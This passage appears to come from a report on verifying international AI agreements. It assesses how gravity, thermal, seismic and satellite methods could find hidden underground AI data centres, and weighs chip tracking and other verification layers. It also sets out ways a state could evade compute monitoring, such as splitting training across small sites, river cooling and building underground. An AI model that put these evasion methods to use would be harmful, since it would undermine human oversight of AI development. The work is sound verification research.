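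Geophysics also helps after inspectors enter a facility. Suppose the owner of the reference facility shows them the two halls on one side and says there are no others. Those two account for 64 of the 128 microgals measured at the centre of the site, so half the anomaly is unexplained, and the inspectors can ask to see what lies beyond the end wall.

### Disagreement over hidden compute

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include satellite surveillance, but only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing. Scher and Thiergart thought it could make secret construction more likely to be noticed, but warned that it might not distinguish digging for a data centre from other digging.

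They recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on a search for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors have few places to watch. Most data centres contain no AI chips, so a search would mostly find the wrong buildings. A cheat may also not need a large site, because distributed training lets several distant sites train one model together.

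Their example divides 100,000 H100s into 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW. They think a state could hide each site if it had the chips and would accept a cost penalty of perhaps 30%.

The third reason matters most for geophysics, but there was little evidence for it when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The models in the clearest experiments they cite had 150 million and 1.1 billion parameters, very small compared with frontier models, and the larger one lost some performance. Google had trained a much larger model across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart still expected the method to work at full scale.

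If it does, each underground site would be much harder to find. A 6 MW site needs one hall about 48 m long. At a depth of 150 m, it would reduce gravity by 11 microgals, barely above the practical limit. Its vent would cover about 30 square metres, or two to three HotSat-2 pixels, so the thermal image would be less affected than the gravity survey.

Chip tracking cannot trace chips that left the factory before tracking began, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two approaches as complementary. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

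Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more optimistic about verification as a whole in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They list satellite images and open-source information among "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement the layers. Measuring devices in a known data centre cannot locate an unknown one, so the search for hidden sites seems to rest mainly on the human layers. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. For whistleblowers, it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

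Wasil and colleagues stress what they call national technical means, the methods a government can use without the other side's permission. These are remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They are optimistic about infrared imaging, but their own table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

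Teague and colleagues consider underground sites an easier way to hide a data centre than the seabed, mainly because of repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on all the chips in the reference facility would be interrupted about once an hour. Technicians can walk to a faulty rack in a cavern, but they cannot reach one in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. They give no probabilities for this ranking.

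Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect undisguised data centres down to about 10 MW. This limit comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four below it. They say that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if the owner tries to conceal them, though concealing the larger size would be difficult. They made no estimate for geophysical methods because, they argue, concealment can suppress the signals. It can suppress those from heat, vibration and current, but not the signal from the missing rock.

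Nobody in this debate seems to have published a probability of detecting a buried computing site. Much of the disagreement is about how small a site matters, and the proposals differ enormously. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one proposal prohibits any cluster above 10¹⁹ calculations a second, and another sets the limit at 10²⁰. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so the reference facility runs at five times the first limit but stays under the second. A third proposal requires monitoring from 16 H100s upwards. With cooling and other equipment, 16 H100s would draw about 30 kW, too little for any method described here to detect underground.

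As chips improve, searchers must also look for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in performance per watt. At that rate, a site of about 10 MW would match the reference facility's computing power after five years.

### The reference facility at an unknown location

Suppose the reference facility is somewhere in the 100,000 square kilometres and its government denies that it exists. Without permission to fly, searchers have only satellites and their own intelligence sources. InSAR and Landsat, with its 100 m pixels, would both produce too many false alarms to pick out the site. HotSat-2 could detect a single hot vent, but it would take about five years to photograph the territory once, and the operator could avoid having a hot vent by cooling the halls with river water.

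Leads that narrow the search help more than better sensors would. If grid records, spoil heaps and purchase records reduce the area to 1,000 square kilometres, HotSat-2 could photograph it in about 19 nights. Even in an area that size, the earlier calculation gives an alarm that two methods agree on only a 7.5% chance of being real, so a third method would be necessary. The chance should be higher for a vent that fills several whole pixels, because few other things on an empty hillside look like one.

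Whether a search succeeds would depend largely on the builders' choices. It would probably find a recently dug site with one large vent and a new power line. A purely physical search would probably miss a site that predates the image archives, sits beside a power station and discharges its heat into a river. The most likely way to find that site would be through an informant or a gap in the chip records.

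### The reference facility in a suspected valley

Suppose leads point to a valley of 10 square kilometres, and the government admits inspectors and lets them fly over it. Suppose also that the halls lie under the valley's level floor.

On the first day, an aircraft flies 50 km of lines spaced 200 m apart in about 15 minutes, carrying a magnetometer to look for the supply cable. It repeats the flight at night with a thermal camera to look for the vent. Over the next two days, the team sets out about 63 geophones 400 m apart and records overnight. In quiet countryside, a geophone above the halls should pick up even a single well-balanced pump.

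Four gravity crews start at the same time and measure 1,000 stations, 100 m apart, in five days. About eight stations should show at least half of the peak anomaly. The crews then fill in the square kilometre around the peak at 50 m spacing, which takes another two or three days.

A seismic reflection survey can check whether there is a flat reflector about 140 m down. If the owner still denies everything and the agreement allows drilling, three holes drilled at random inside the 200 m square have a 78% chance of hitting at least one hall, and using the gravity map to place them should improve those odds. The whole investigation could take about three weeks, within the 60 days allowed for a test-ban inspection.

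The inspectors would still find the site even if the operator switched everything off when they arrived, because the gravity anomaly, the reflector and the access tunnel would remain. They could miss it if the halls lay under a steep hillside, inside an old mine or much deeper.

A survey that finds nothing would also be informative here. Suppose the inspectors thought there was an even chance of a site in the valley, and their combined methods would find one 95% of the time. A clean survey would then lower the chance to about 5%. They would learn almost nothing from the same survey in a valley picked at random, because the territory contains 10,000 areas of that size. One team spending three weeks on each area would need nearly 600 years to survey them all.
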